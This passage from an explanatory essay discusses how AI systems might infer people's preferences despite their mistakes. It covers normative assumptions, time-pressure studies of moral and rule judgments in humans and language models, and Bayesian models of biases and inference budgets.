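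They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most of us would accept is usually more complex than the strange ones. A realistic account of human error has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

A builder therefore needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the chess example, the builder need only assume that the player wants the same thing both times and chooses better with more time. This is usually reasonable, but it can fail in very fast games, where players may be racing the clock.

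Response times are also behavior, so interpreting them still requires such assumptions. Interviews require them too. If the player says that losing the queen was an accident, the builder still has to assume that the player is trying to tell the truth. That is a much weaker assumption than assuming the player wanted every move, so the result is no reason to give up. People routinely agree about one another's mistakes, which suggests that they share many of the necessary assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that views of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, so builders cannot take every such assumption for granted.

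### Moral dilemmas with and without a deadline

The idea that slower judgments are better is hard to test on moral dilemmas, because no computer program can grade the answers. The best-known collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide who should die when a driverless car's brakes fail. By October 2017, it had received more than 30 million responses.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) analyzed 22,451 of these judgments from 1,727 people in the United States. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as age, and used the weights to calculate the probability p that the person would make the car swerve. They measured certainty as the distance between p and 0.5. People answered faster when certainty was higher.

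Nobody had a deadline, so the drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern, although crowded scenes may also take longer to read. Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude all these judgments, fast or slow, because the cases are hypothetical.

In a virtual-reality experiment that Leon Sütfeld and colleagues published in 2017, people steered a car that had to hit one of two obstacles, which could be objects, animals or humans. Their choices tended to be less consistent under severe time pressure. This is an argument against making driverless cars copy split-second decisions, since the cars could instead follow a rule that people had chosen calmly beforehand.

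The amount of time people have can also change what they base their judgments on. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues about rules whose wording and purpose conflict. For example, a rule might ban shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the opposite. One group of participants had to answer within four seconds, and another had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

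| Effect on the share who said the visitor broke the rule | Four-second limit | 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the wording | +48 points | +66 points |
| Breaking the purpose | +39 points | +24 points |

People were 9 points more likely to condemn the new shoes than the dirty feet when they were in a hurry, and 42 points more likely after a delay (the first row minus the second).

It is unclear whether the delay improved these judgments. Someone who thinks rules should be predictable will prefer the delayed answers, while someone who thinks rules should serve their purpose will prefer the hurried ones. The delayed group also had to write a short justification, and citing a rule's wording is easier than describing its spirit. The change may therefore have come from writing reasons rather than from the extra time, as in the jam experiment. A third group with no deadline and no forced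 delay would show which condition moved people away from their usual judgment.

Nunes and colleagues also gave such cases to language models, telling them either that they had four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. The models' actual processing time did not change. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 weighed a rule's wording and purpose the same way under both instructions. When told to reflect, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, like people, were more likely to condemn cases that broke only the wording. Nunes and colleagues suggest that a model shows its grasp of rules by ignoring a limit that applies only to humans. This is reasonable for a model that judges cases itself, but a model meant to predict hurried people should respond to the limit. Their argument also assumes that time pressure stops people from applying rules competently, and the human data do not show this.

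A fairer test of improvement would show participants both their hurried and delayed answers a week later and ask which they stand by. Researchers should not reveal which answer was which, since people may favor the slower one just because it was slower.

### Inferring people's limits along with their aims

Between taking every choice at face value and discarding the hurried ones, a builder can try to infer what limited each choice. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

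P(aims, limits | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | aims, limits) × P(aims, limits)

The model compares many combinations of aims and limits, and gives more weight to those that were plausible beforehand and make the observed behavior likely. The normative assumptions are in the prior, the term that sets how plausible each combination is before any behavior is observed.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman applied this idea in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). As Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the method infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Suppose a reward of value u feels worth u/(1 + d) when it is d minutes away. A café meal is worth 12 and a donut 7. The café is five minutes from home. One donut shop is three minutes from home in another direction, and a second is on the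 way to the café, one minute before it.

At home, the café feels worth 2 and the nearer donut 1.75, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, the donut feels worth 7 and the café 6, so the person buys a donut. Someone who only wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, so the route is evidence, though not proof, that the person was heading for the café and gave in on the way. They may instead have changed their mind, or they may like the second shop better. A learner that didn't account for temptation would conclude from the purchase that the person prefers donuts.

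In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas extend the approach to how much thinking a person does. They assume a person follows a step-by-step procedure, such as searching through possible chess moves, until a hidden budget runs out, and they infer that budget from the person's behavior. If a player loses the queen because they searched only one move ahead, the mistake reflects a small budget rather than a wish to lose.

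Chess clocks can test this interpretation. If the inferred budgets shrink as players run out of time, they probably measure something real. But hurried people may also look at different information, as in the framing experiments, and a model that represents hurry only as a shorter search would then infer the wrong aims.

An assistant can also ask people what they want. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their programming. That user has already stated a considered aim, so Claude does not have to predict what they would think after five days.
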